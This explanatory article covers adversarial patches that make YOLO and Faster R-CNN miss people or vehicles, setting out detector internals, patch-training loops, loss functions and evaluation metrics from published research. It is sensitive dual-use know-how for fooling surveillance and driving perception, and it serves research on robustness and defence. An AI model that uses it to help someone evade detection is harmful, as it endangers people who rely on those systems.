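# Adversarial patches that make YOLO and Faster R-CNN miss objects

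## What vanishing patches are and how detectors find objects

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. A vanishing patch is a printed or pasted image whose pixels an attacker has optimized so that the detector leaves a plainly visible object off that list. In an early demonstration from KU Leuven in Belgium, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed YOLOv2, a popular detector, drawing a rectangle around a person without a patch but not around a person holding a printed patch about 40 cm on a side.

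An attack can make a detector miss an object, give it the wrong label while leaving its box in place, or report an object that does not exist. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call these outcomes object vanishing, miscategorization and object fabrication. Vanishing is also called hiding, disappearance or evasion. The outcomes also differ in the errors they produce. According to *TOG* (2020), which describes digital attacks of all three kinds, vanishing attacks reduce recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Miscategorization keeps the same boxes but reduces precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. Nguyen and colleagues also classify attacks that only shrink a box as vanishing, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

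A patch may be universal, working across many images, or specific to a single image. Image-specific attacks are generally stronger, but they need a new optimization for every image, so they are impractical for someone holding a cardboard patch in front of a video camera. The survey's table lists the Leuven patch as image-specific. This appears to be a mistake, because Thys and colleagues optimized one pattern over many photographs of pedestrians and then tested it on a separate set.

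A white-box attacker has the detector's weights and can compute how each pixel of the patch changes the detector's output. A black-box attacker doesn't have this access and usually trains the patch on a substitute detector, hoping it will also work on the target. White-box results approximate the worst case, which is why *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses them to benchmark defences.

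### How YOLO produces its boxes

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced YOLO in *You Only Look Once*. It divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. The network predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass, which makes YOLO a one-stage detector. The early patch papers mostly attacked the second version, YOLOv2, which Redmon and Farhadi (2016) described in *YOLO9000*.

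YOLOv2 takes an image of, say, 416 × 416 pixels and shrinks it by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Every cell carries five anchors, preset box shapes that Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in the training data. That makes 845 candidate boxes for one image, whether it shows a crowd or an empty street. For each candidate the network outputs a vector:

[x, y, width, height, objectness, class 1, class 2, … class n]

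The first four numbers place the box. The network limits x and y to between 0 and 1, so that the centre of the box cannot leave its cell, and scales the anchor's width and height up or down by an exponential factor. The fifth number, the objectness score, is the network's estimate of whether the box contains any object. Training pushes this score towards the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one, which is their overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A low objectness score can therefore mean empty background or a badly fitting box. The remaining numbers are class scores, the network's estimates of how likely each kind of object is, given that the box contains an object.

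Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked a YOLOv2 model with a 19 × 19 grid and 80 classes. Each cell outputs 425 numbers, 85 for each of its five anchors, and the whole image has 1,805 candidate boxes.

Almost all of these candidates have to go. YOLOv2 multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score and drops the box if the product falls below a confidence threshold. Take a box with objectness 0.8 and a person score of 0.9: the product is 0.72, and the box stays. If a patch pulls the objectness down to 0.2 and leaves the class score alone, the product is 0.18. Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as YOLOv2's default threshold but used 0.1 in their own experiments, so this box would disappear under the default setting and survive under theirs. Because the two scores multiply, lowering either one is enough. (Some later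 YOLO versions have no separate objectness score, and for them the class score does both jobs.)

Several of the boxes that pass the threshold usually describe the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains.

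### How Faster R-CNN produces its boxes

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object, and the second classifies each region. Both stages use the same feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that a backbone network computes from the whole image.

The first stage is the region proposal network (RPN). In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), this small network slides over the feature map and evaluates nine anchors at each position, in three sizes and three aspect ratios. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score and four corrections to the box. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels has roughly 60 × 40 positions, or about 20,000 anchors. A first round of NMS, which removes only boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one with an IoU above 0.7, leaves around 2,000 proposals. The RPN ranks these by objectness and passes on the best, for instance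 the top 300.

The second stage is an earlier detector, introduced in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It cuts each proposed region out of the feature map, pools it to a fixed size such as 7 × 7, and computes a probability for each object class and for "background". These probabilities sum to one. It also refines the box separately for each class. Another round of NMS, run class by class, gives the final list of detections.

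Objectness has different roles in YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 multiplies the objectness score into the final confidence, so lowering the score also lowers the confidence. Faster R-CNN uses objectness only to select which regions reach the second stage, and the final confidence comes from the class probabilities computed there. If a proposal's objectness drops from 0.95 to 0.6 but it still ranks among the top 300, the second stage still classifies it, and the lower objectness doesn't reduce its final confidence.

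In the original Faster R-CNN paper, Ren and colleagues tested how much a fixed second-stage detector depends on the ranking of its proposals. They discarded the objectness scores and picked proposals at random. With 1,000 random proposals, the detector's mean average precision (mAP, an overall accuracy score explained below) was 55.8%, against 56.8% with the 300 best-ranked ones. With 100 random proposals it fell to 44.6%, while the 100 best-ranked gave 55.1%. The test involved no attacker, but it suggests that scrambling the ranking does little harm as long as many proposals go through, and that an attack on the first stage has to keep nearly every usable box from reaching the second.

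### Why one object is hard to erase

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is all an attacker has to change, while a detector gives thousands. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap a single object, so if an attack suppresses the best box, NMS selects another.

Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, surround the same person and overlap so heavily that NMS treats them as duplicates. The confidence threshold is 0.5, and the scores in this example are invented.

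| Situation | Box A | Box B | Box C | Detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | A |
| Patch suppresses A | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | B |
| Patch suppresses A and B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | C |
| Patch suppresses all three | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | nothing |

Without a patch, NMS keeps box A and removes B and C, so B and C affect the output only when A is gone. The detector misses the person only in the last row, and with a threshold of 0.25 it would still report box C there.

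This redundancy is partly deliberate. When Ren and colleagues train the RPN, they label every anchor whose IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 as positive, so several anchors can be trained to detect the same person. In YOLO, more than one cell can predict a good box for an object that is large or near the border of several cells.

Eykholt and colleagues describe further difficulties. A classifier normally receives an image in which the object is centred and fills much of the frame, whereas a detector must handle objects at any position and size. As a stop sign moves through a car camera's view, it passes from one grid cell to the next, and the perturbation has to work in all of them. A detector can also use an object's surroundings, which a sticker on the sign does not change.

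A patch needs careful training because it must suppress many candidate boxes, but this is possible because the boxes' scores are not independent. Neighbouring anchors draw on largely the same pixels. In one of the networks that Ren and colleagues used, each position of the RPN responds to a region 228 pixels across. A pattern in the middle of a person's body therefore affects the scores of many boxes at once, and an attacker who optimizes against all of them can lower them together. Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's objectness scores across the image and found them suppressed where the patched people stood.

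### How researchers count a miss

Recall, the simplest measure, is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Calculating it requires a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, Thys and colleagues' best patch, pasted digitally onto test photographs, cut YOLOv2's recall for people to 26.46%. The baseline was 100% because they used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the list of people to find.

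Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. Evaluators sort all the predicted boxes for a class from highest to lowest confidence and record precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting curve. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box reaches a set value, usually 0.5. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. Some papers also average over a range of IoU requirements. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) does so from 0.5 to 0.95, and its mAP equals its AP because it scores only the person class. Including the stricter requirements lowers the scores, so they are not comparable with scores at 0.5.

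The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects, images or video frames in which the detector misses the target. It is easier to interpret than AP, but it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of defences, counts a person as hidden unless some box has a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5. If the only well-placed box has a confidence of 0.7, the attack counts as a success under this rule, but the same box counts as a detection at the threshold of 0.4 used by Thys and colleagues.

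AP has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. If a patch lowers every person's score from 0.9 to 0.3 in a set of images without false alarms, AP stays the same, provided the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes. But a camera system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss everyone.

AP can also exaggerate an attack's effect. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show patched pedestrians whom the detector covers with several fragments, or with one box around the upper body. No box reaches an IoU of 0.5, so AP collapses, and the same matching rule distorts any success rate based on it. A car that brakes for detected pedestrians would presumably still brake for these. The paper proposes counting a person as hidden only if no box touches them at all. Wu and colleagues had already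 partly addressed the problem by recording a "partial success" when the remaining box covered less than half of the person.

Researchers use control patches to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. A control is a grey, white, random or upside-down patch of the same size in the same place. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48 with a plain grey one and 10.7 with the trained one, so covering alone accounts for about 16 of the 53 points lost. Thys and colleagues' noise patch left recall at 87.14%. Wu and colleagues' printed YOLOv2 pattern performed poorly when held upside-down, which suggests that a busy texture alone is not enough.

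Recent papers include the control in the measure of attack success. *AdvScene* (2026) reports an "attack gain", the failures the patch causes beyond those caused by a difficult view alone. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, argue that subtracting a baseline can understate an attack when the grey patch alone causes many failures. They count only images in which the detector still finds the person behind a grey patch, and measure how often the trained patch makes it fail. On this measure, white-box patches, again applied digitally, caused the recent detectors YOLO11s and YOLO26s to fail in 78.3% and 65.3% of images. Most of these failures were true disappearances, with no box returned for the person (72.8% and 62.2% of images). In the remaining failures, the detector returned a box in the wrong place.

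## How a patch is trained

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights until its output fits a fixed set of images. Patch training uses the same calculation but freezes the weights and adjusts part of the image. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), a study of printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, points out that a neural network has to be differentiable to be trained. This property also lets a white-box attacker calculate how a small change in each pixel alters the output.

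### The training loop

Thys and colleagues trained their patch against YOLOv2 in a loop that later work has largely kept. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe most patch-training pipelines, including their own, as similar to it. It runs as follows:

1. Run YOLOv2 over a collection of photographs and keep the boxes it draws around people.
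2. Fill the patch with random pixel values.
3. Take a batch of photographs and paste a randomly altered copy of the patch onto each person, at a fixed position relative to the box.
4. Feed the patched photographs to YOLOv2 and compute a loss, a single number that is high while the detector still finds people.
5. Work out how each patch pixel affects the loss, change the pixels slightly to lower it, and go back to step 3.

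The update in step 5 uses Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of the step for each pixel. The loss has three parts:

L = L_obj + α·L_nps + β·L_tv

In the version that worked best, L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalizes noisy patterns. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial and error.

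Because the boxes come from the detector, nobody has to label the photographs by hand. Thys and colleagues presume that footage from the scene under attack would give a stronger patch there, but they don't report a result showing this. They used photographs from INRIA, a dataset of mostly full-body pedestrians. They avoided the larger COCO and Pascal VOC datasets, where a "person" may be only a hand and there is no consistent place to put a patch. Wu and colleagues did use COCO, taking 10,000 images with people in them, and used printed posters to compare patches trained on COCO and INRIA. Their INRIA-trained patch hid people well from YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors.

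In 2026, Liang and colleagues used this training loop, which was built for an earlier detector, against eleven models, changing little besides the detection part of the loss. The method only requires a differentiable number from the model that falls as detection fails. For YOLO11s and YOLO26s, this number is the highest person confidence. For detectors that match image regions to a text prompt, it is the best match between a region and the word "person". For vision-language models, which write out a box as text, it is the likelihood of the symbol that opens the box.

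### One patch for many images and views

In general form, the attacker looks for the patch P that minimizes

E[ L_det( f( paste(x, t(P)) ) ) ] + α·L_nps(P) + β·L_tv(P)

Here x is a random training image, t is a random change to the patch, "paste" puts the changed patch on each person, and f is the frozen detector. L_det is the detection part of the loss, and E is its average over all images and changes. Averaging over t is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool image classifiers. Researchers can't compute the average over every possible tilt and shade, so they estimate it by drawing new random changes at each step.

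In an invented example, patch A lowers a person's detection score to 0.05 when held upright but leaves it at 0.85 when tilted, while patch B lowers it to 0.30 in both positions. Training only on upright patches would favour A. If half the training copies are tilted, training favours B because its average score is 0.30, compared with 0.45 for A. At a detection threshold of 0.4, B hides the person in both positions.

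Averaging over x makes the patch universal. In one photograph, brightening a certain patch pixel may lower the score only because that person is wearing a white shirt. In others, the same change has no effect or raises the score. Over thousands of people, these chance effects tend to cancel out while recurring effects add up, so the pattern comes to depend more on the detector than on any particular photograph. This matters more for people than for the stop signs targeted in earlier attacks, because people differ in clothing, pose and surroundings.

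Testing a universal patch on held-out photographs shows whether it works beyond its training images, and photographs of a different kind are a harder test. Liang and colleagues trained patches on 1,324 images and then tried them on street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset. Measured against a grey patch as before, the failure rate for YOLO11s was 86.1% on the street scenes, slightly above the 78.3% on held-out images like those in training. For YOLO26s, it dropped from 65.3% on the held-out images to 38.7% on the street scenes. A universal patch also does not work on every detector. Some of the test photographs show people in T-shirts with patterns optimized against older detectors, and all eleven models still found at least 95% of those people.

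Each random change to the patch simulates something that happens to it between printing and detection. The ranges below come from *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic patches against that family of image models.

| Random change | What it stands for | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A tilted patch or camera | Up to 20° either way |
| Resizing | Distance, and objects of different sizes | 25% to 125% of the original size |
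| Shear | Perspective when seen from an angle | Shear parameter up to 0.7 either way |
| Brightness and contrast | Lighting | Brightness ±0.1, contrast × 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Added noise | Variation in the environment | Standard deviation 0.1 |

Thys and colleagues also rotated the patch by up to 20° and varied its size, noise, brightness and contrast. They left out shear and similar distortions, which they listed as future work.

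Without such variation, a patch can fail when it moves even slightly. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, trained patches to make YOLOv3 miss every object in the image, and measured the share of objects lost compared with a plain white patch. A patch trained at a fixed spot removed 95% of objects when tested there, but only about 18% when it moved by as little as one pixel. A patch trained at random positions removed 72.1% wherever it was placed. Eykholt and colleagues had found that their early stop-sign perturbations failed once the sign moved within the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during training.

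Athalye and colleagues found that making an adversarial image work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch has a fixed area, so training it for greater tolerance probably lowers its maximum effectiveness, as in the drop from 95% to 72.1%.

It is less clear how much random changes during training help a printed patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches trained with random positions but no other variation, and these failed to make objects vanish. Wu and colleagues printed a patch trained with resizing only. Their patch trained with all the random changes did better on AP, but its advantage was smaller when they counted the people each patch hid. Resizing may explain the difference between the two studies, since a patch scaled to fit each person appears at many sizes during training, whereas Pavlitskaya and colleagues' first patches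 had a single size.

The random changes only approximate the real world, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation can be good enough. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints.

### Keeping the gradient intact

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each patch pixel. The attacker computes it by multiplying the derivatives of every step between the patch and the loss. If one step has no usable derivative, the attacker cannot compute the gradient through that step, and the optimizer has no information about which way to change the pixels.

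Gradients can be traced back to the patch through rotation, resizing and lighting changes because each pixel of the final image is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant. Suppose an image pixel takes 75% of its value from patch pixel a and 25% from patch pixel b, and a contrast change then multiplies the result by 0.8, giving 0.6a + 0.2b. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in that image pixel, the pixel contributes 1.2 to the gradient for a and 0.4 to the gradient for b. The full gradient for a is the sum of the contributions from every image pixel that a affects. Athalye and colleagues likewise treated each pixel of their rendered turtle, for a given pose, as a weighted sum of points on its surface.

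A detector's final yes-or-no decisions can hide small improvements in a patch. With a confidence threshold of 0.4, a box whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.7 stays on the list of detections, so a loss based only on which boxes are listed would not change. Liang and colleagues therefore compute the loss from the scores the model produces before its final decision.

The pixels must also stay valid colours. Athalye and colleagues clip any value outside the range from 0 to 1. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), which otherwise follows Thys and colleagues' procedure, adds a term to the loss that penalises such values.

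### Total variation and distance

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In the form that Thys and colleagues use, each pixel is compared with the one below it and the one to its right:

L_tv = Σ √( (pixel − pixel below)² + (pixel − pixel to the right)² )

For patches of 3 × 3 grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the sum runs over the four pixels that have both neighbours.

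| Pattern | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 5.66 |
| Gradual ramp | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 |
| One sharp edge | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

In the checkerboard, every comparison gives a difference of 1, so each of the four terms is √2 (about 1.41). In the ramp, each term is 0.5. The sharp edge has two terms of 1 and two of 0, so its total is the same as the ramp's. The penalty is therefore small for a few bold shapes with crisp borders and large for speckle, where the brightness keeps jumping back and forth.

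Eykholt and colleagues adopted total variation for their stop-sign attacks after a different penalty, on the overall size of the perturbation, had produced very pixelated patterns. The pixelation weakened the attack, especially as the camera moved away, and smoother perturbations worked from further off. They noticed this in early experiments rather than in a measured comparison, but the optics make it plausible. From far enough away, each camera pixel covers a 2 × 2 block of the checkerboard and records the average, 0.5, so the pattern turns into plain grey. At the same distance, the camera would still record blocks four pixels wide as distinct black and white areas.

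A camera can lose much of a patch's detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, trained decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. Their patch has 256 pixels across 2 metres, and each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so about seven patch pixels fit across one camera pixel. They blur the patch to match during training so that the optimizer cannot rely on detail the camera would not record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, also simulate blur during training. They build the patch from a self-similar pattern so that it works across scales and when a nearby camera captures only part of it.

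Wu and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. Their patch has 250 × 150 pixels, and shrinking it to fit a person almost always skips certain pixels, so those receive hardly any gradient from the detector. A small total-variation penalty ties them to their neighbours, so that they get optimized too.

Bagley and colleagues built coarse structure into the patch. At each training step, an algorithm divides the patch into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels that share one flat colour. The grouping is another yes-or-no decision, so they treat it as fixed while they compute the gradient. Every pixel in a group then receives the group's average gradient. Pasted digitally onto test photographs, their best patch cut YOLOv2's AP for people to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for Thys and colleagues' patch and 92.23 for random pixels. Grouping the pixels only after training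 gave 30.64, so the benefit came from grouping them during training. Part of the gain may be luck, since they tried settings from 500 to 4,000 superpixels and the older method had no comparable search.

In the same experiments, the total-variation term made a negligible difference to digital attacks. This is weak evidence against using the term, because superpixels already suppress speckle and a digital test involves no camera.

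### The non-printability score

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The non-printability score, which Thys and colleagues took from Sharif and colleagues' work on eyeglass frames, compares each patch pixel with a list of printable colours. It takes the distance to the nearest colour on the list and adds these distances up:

L_nps = Σ (distance from the pixel to the nearest printable colour)

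Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a patch has four pixels.

| Pixel | Distances to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Smallest distance | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The score is 0.1 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.35. The last column uses another definition, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues give in the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. It multiplies a colour's distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. Both versions give zero for a colour on the list, but they can rank other colours differently. The pixel at 0.75 is the furthest from any printable grey, but its product is smaller than those of the black and white pixels because it lies fairly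 close to two printable greys. Liang and colleagues use a third version, the average of the squared smallest distances, which is about 0.011 for these pixels. A weight that suits one version may be far too large or too small for another.

Taking the smallest distance also limits the search. The pixel at 0.75 is nearest to 0.9, so the penalty pushes it towards 0.9 and never towards 0.5, even if 0.5 would hide people better. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that the two nearest inks both influence the pixel. They also measured their own printer's inks, whereas most earlier work used a generic list.

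The score covers only some printing errors. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a printer may also render a colour differently from how it looks on screen. One remedy is to include this error in the random changes, as Athalye and colleagues did when they found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next. Shrestha and colleagues put a differentiable simulation of the printing process into the training loop.

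### Why training may miss the strongest patch

A detector's loss has many local minima, which are patches that no small change to the pixels would improve. Gradient descent settles in one of them, which may not be the lowest. The starting pixels, the order of the images and the random changes can all affect which one it reaches.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated the same training ten times with different random seeds, and the success rates varied by up to 3.75%. They also tried starting the patch as black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise, and none had a clear advantage. So the final strength was fairly stable in their setting, but small improvements are hard to trust. For example, varying the patch's position within each batch raised their success rate from 72.1% to 73.5%, a smaller difference than a change of seed can produce. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches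 Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports similar training curves for four seeds against YOLOv5, though the seeds were hand-picked.

Some results suggest that training doesn't always find the strongest possible patch. Bagley and colleagues trained a patch by Thys and colleagues' method but left out the non-printability score. The new patch was weaker, leaving YOLOv2 with an AP of 44.60, compared with 24.97 for the original. Removing a penalty gives the optimizer more freedom, so the best patch it could reach should be at least as strong in a digital test. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the new one ended in a worse local minimum.

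Wu and colleagues simulated crumpling fabric to make training more realistic, but the patch became weaker, even on flat posters. They attribute this to the simulation making optimization harder. They also found that shrinking the training images gave stronger attacks on Faster R-CNN, even though the detector received much larger images in the test.

A patch that fails is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because another run or setting might have succeeded. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* acknowledges that a different range of sizes, learning rate, optimizer or number of passes through the data could give stronger patches than its own. Trying the alternatives is slow because a single patch took about three and a half hours to train on a high-end consumer graphics card.

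## Lowering objectness, class scores or both in YOLO

An attacker can train a patch against YOLOv2 to lower the objectness score, the class score or their product, either for the highest-scoring box or for all boxes at once. The choice affects how effective the patch is and whether the detector drops the person's box or keeps it under another label.

### Four detection losses

For box i in a patched image, let oᵢ be the objectness score and cᵢ the score for the class under attack, such as "person". Let sᵢ be a raw score, which is the value before the network maps it to the range from 0 to 1.

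| Loss | Formula for one image | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Class | max cᵢ over all boxes | Eykholt and colleagues |
| Objectness | max oᵢ over all boxes | Thys and colleagues |
| Product | max (oᵢ × cᵢ) over all boxes | Thys and colleagues |
| Squared hinge | Σ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)², summed over all boxes | Wu and colleagues |

Eykholt and colleagues designed the class loss for stop signs, and Thys and colleagues tried it on people, along with losses that lower objectness or both scores. The formula for the product follows *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023), a study of patches that resemble artworks. *AdvART* averages the loss over the images in a batch and uses only the highest-scoring box in each image to speed up training.

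The hinge loss uses raw scores, which are positive when the network detects a person in the box and negative when it doesn't. For one-stage detectors, Wu and colleagues use the raw score for the "person" class, although they call the whole term an objectness loss.

Suppose YOLOv2 places three boxes on one person, with the invented scores below. So that one set of numbers is enough, the raw score here is the log-odds of the product p, ln(p / (1 − p)). A product of 0.5 then has a raw score of 0, and a product of about 0.27 has one of −1.

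| Box | Objectness | Person score | Product | Raw score | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.48 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 | −1.17 | 0 |

The objectness loss lowers the score of box A, the product loss that of box B, and the class loss that of box C. The hinge lowers the scores of A and B together. At a detection threshold of 0.4, YOLO would discard box C anyway, so the first steps with the class loss don't remove a detection. The class score assumes that the box contains an object, so a nearly empty box can still have a high one.

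The maximum depends on only one box at a time. If a small change to the patch lowers the objectness of B but not of A, the maximum stays at 0.90 and the gradient doesn't reflect the change. Once A has dropped below 0.80, B becomes the maximum and the next step targets B. The maximum then alternates between the two boxes as their scores fall. In practice, both scores often fall together because neighbouring boxes share many pixels. A photograph of a crowd is harder because each step targets only the person whose box has the highest score.

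The hinge adds up the penalties of all the boxes, and because each penalty is squared, its slope is proportional to how far the score lies above −1. In the example, the slope is 3.15 for B, 2.32 for A and zero for C. Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the patch doesn't use up its limited capacity on scores that are already far below the detection threshold. A plain maximum has no cut-off. If the best box in a photograph has an objectness of 0.05, the detector already misses the person, but lowering the score to 0.04 still reduces the loss.

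How far the patch must lower the score depends on the detection threshold. On the example's scale, the hinge loss stops lowering the product at 0.27, which is low enough to hide the object at a threshold of 0.4 but not at YOLOv2's default of 0.25.

Using raw scores also changes which photographs influence training most. YOLOv2 converts the raw objectness score to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the best box has an objectness of 0.99 in one photograph and 0.5 in another. With a loss on the converted score, the gradient with respect to the raw score is 0.0099 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the more confident detection has less influence. A hinge on the raw scores reverses the order, with gradients of about 11.2 and 2.

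### The comparison on people

Thys and colleagues trained patches with the first three losses and pasted them onto the INRIA test photographs, applying the same random changes as in training. They chose the threshold of 0.4 from the precision-recall curve for the clean photographs.

| Patch | Recall | Points below random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| Random noise | 87.14% | |
| Class loss | 77.58% | 9.56 |
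| Product loss | 39.31% | 47.83 |
| Objectness loss | 26.46% | 60.68 |

The class loss beat random noise by less than 10 points, while the objectness loss beat it by about 61. The objectness loss also gave the lowest average precision, so its advantage does not depend on the 0.4 threshold.

Since the reference boxes are YOLOv2's own detections without the patch, a recall of 26.46% means that YOLOv2 still made about a quarter of those detections with the patch present. People it had missed without the patch aren't counted. This suits the study's aim of measuring how many of a surveillance system's alarms a patch would prevent, but it doesn't give the share of all the people present who were still detected.

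The table has one figure per loss and no repeated runs. The 13-point gap between the objectness and product losses is wider than the variation Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw between random seeds, though their set-up was different. The gap between either of these losses and the class loss is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Later researchers often followed this result. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), a study of defences, trained its test patches on objectness alone. Of the eight later attacks whose losses Cao and colleagues list, four lower objectness, two lower the product of objectness and class score, and two lower the class score, one of them together with box overlap.

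### Why lowering the class score tends to relabel

In YOLOv2, the class scores of a box sum to one, so a patch that lowers the "person" score must raise the scores of other classes.

Suppose a patch cuts a box's person score from 0.8 to 0.1 but leaves its objectness at 0.9. If the score for "teddy bear" rises to 0.7, the product for that class is 0.63 and the detector reports a teddy bear. If the remaining 0.9 of the class probability is instead spread evenly over the 79 other classes of the COCO dataset, each gets about 0.011. The highest product is then 0.09, still for "person", and the detector drops the box. The class loss is equally low in both cases, so training on it does not favor making the box disappear over changing its label.

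Lowering objectness doesn't have this problem. No class score can exceed 1, so a box with an objectness below 0.4 cannot pass a threshold of 0.4 under any label. Guesmi and colleagues say that lowering objectness hides an object, while lowering the class score makes the detector label a person as something else, such as a dog. Lowering the class score tends to have that effect but doesn't always, as the evenly spread case shows.

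Thys and colleagues found that one of their patches came to look like a teddy bear, and that this class seemed to overpower "person". They had trained the patch with the product loss rather than the class loss, which may seem odd because the product loss includes objectness.

A loss that multiplies objectness (o) by the class score (c) can end up lowering almost only one of them. Lowering the class score by 0.1 reduces the product by 0.1 × o, while lowering objectness by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1 × c. For a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.6, the reductions are 0.09 and 0.06. Once the person score has fallen to 0.2, they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the advantage of lowering the person score grows as it falls. The same can happen with objectness, and small differences early in training may decide which score the patch mainly lowers.

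A patch that works by resembling another class depends on the detector having that class. Thys and colleagues' detector was trained on COCO, whose 80 classes include teddy bears. Pascal VOC's 20 classes don't include them, and a detector trained only on pedestrians has no other class to switch to. Thys and colleagues therefore expected the bear-like patch to transfer less well to detectors trained on other data, and considered the objectness patch less tied to any class. They didn't report measuring either effect.

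Whether changing an object's label is enough for the attacker depends on the system. An alarm that responds only to people would not go off for a person labeled as a teddy bear, but a car might well brake for any object in its path.

### Heat maps of a patched car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) examined YOLOv2's output to see what each loss had changed. They displayed the patches on flat screens mounted on the back and side of a parked car, and switched patches as the camera moved around it. For the analysis, they pasted the patches digitally onto a photograph of the car and drew a heat map showing the sum of the objectness scores of the five boxes in each grid cell.

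With the objectness patches, the objectness sums fell sharply across all the cells, and YOLOv2 detected nothing. With the class patches, the sums stayed high, but the top-scoring class changed in most cells. YOLOv2 still drew a box around the car but labelled it "person".

Hoory and colleagues were surprised that the product patches left much of the objectness in place, even though the same loss did very well in most of the video tests. They concluded that the class score was easier to reduce, and reducing it lowers the product just as well. This matches the arithmetic above, though the maps show only one photograph.

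In the video tests, the attack success rate is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 reports no car, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test | Objectness loss | Class loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the car, one screen | 24.8% | 37% | 43.4% |
| Back of the car, two screens | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74% |
| The same, switching between two sets of patches | 40% | 81% | 67.6% |
| Side of the car, no switching | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
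| Side of the car, switching once | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Quarter circle around the car | 40% | 41.3% | 80% |
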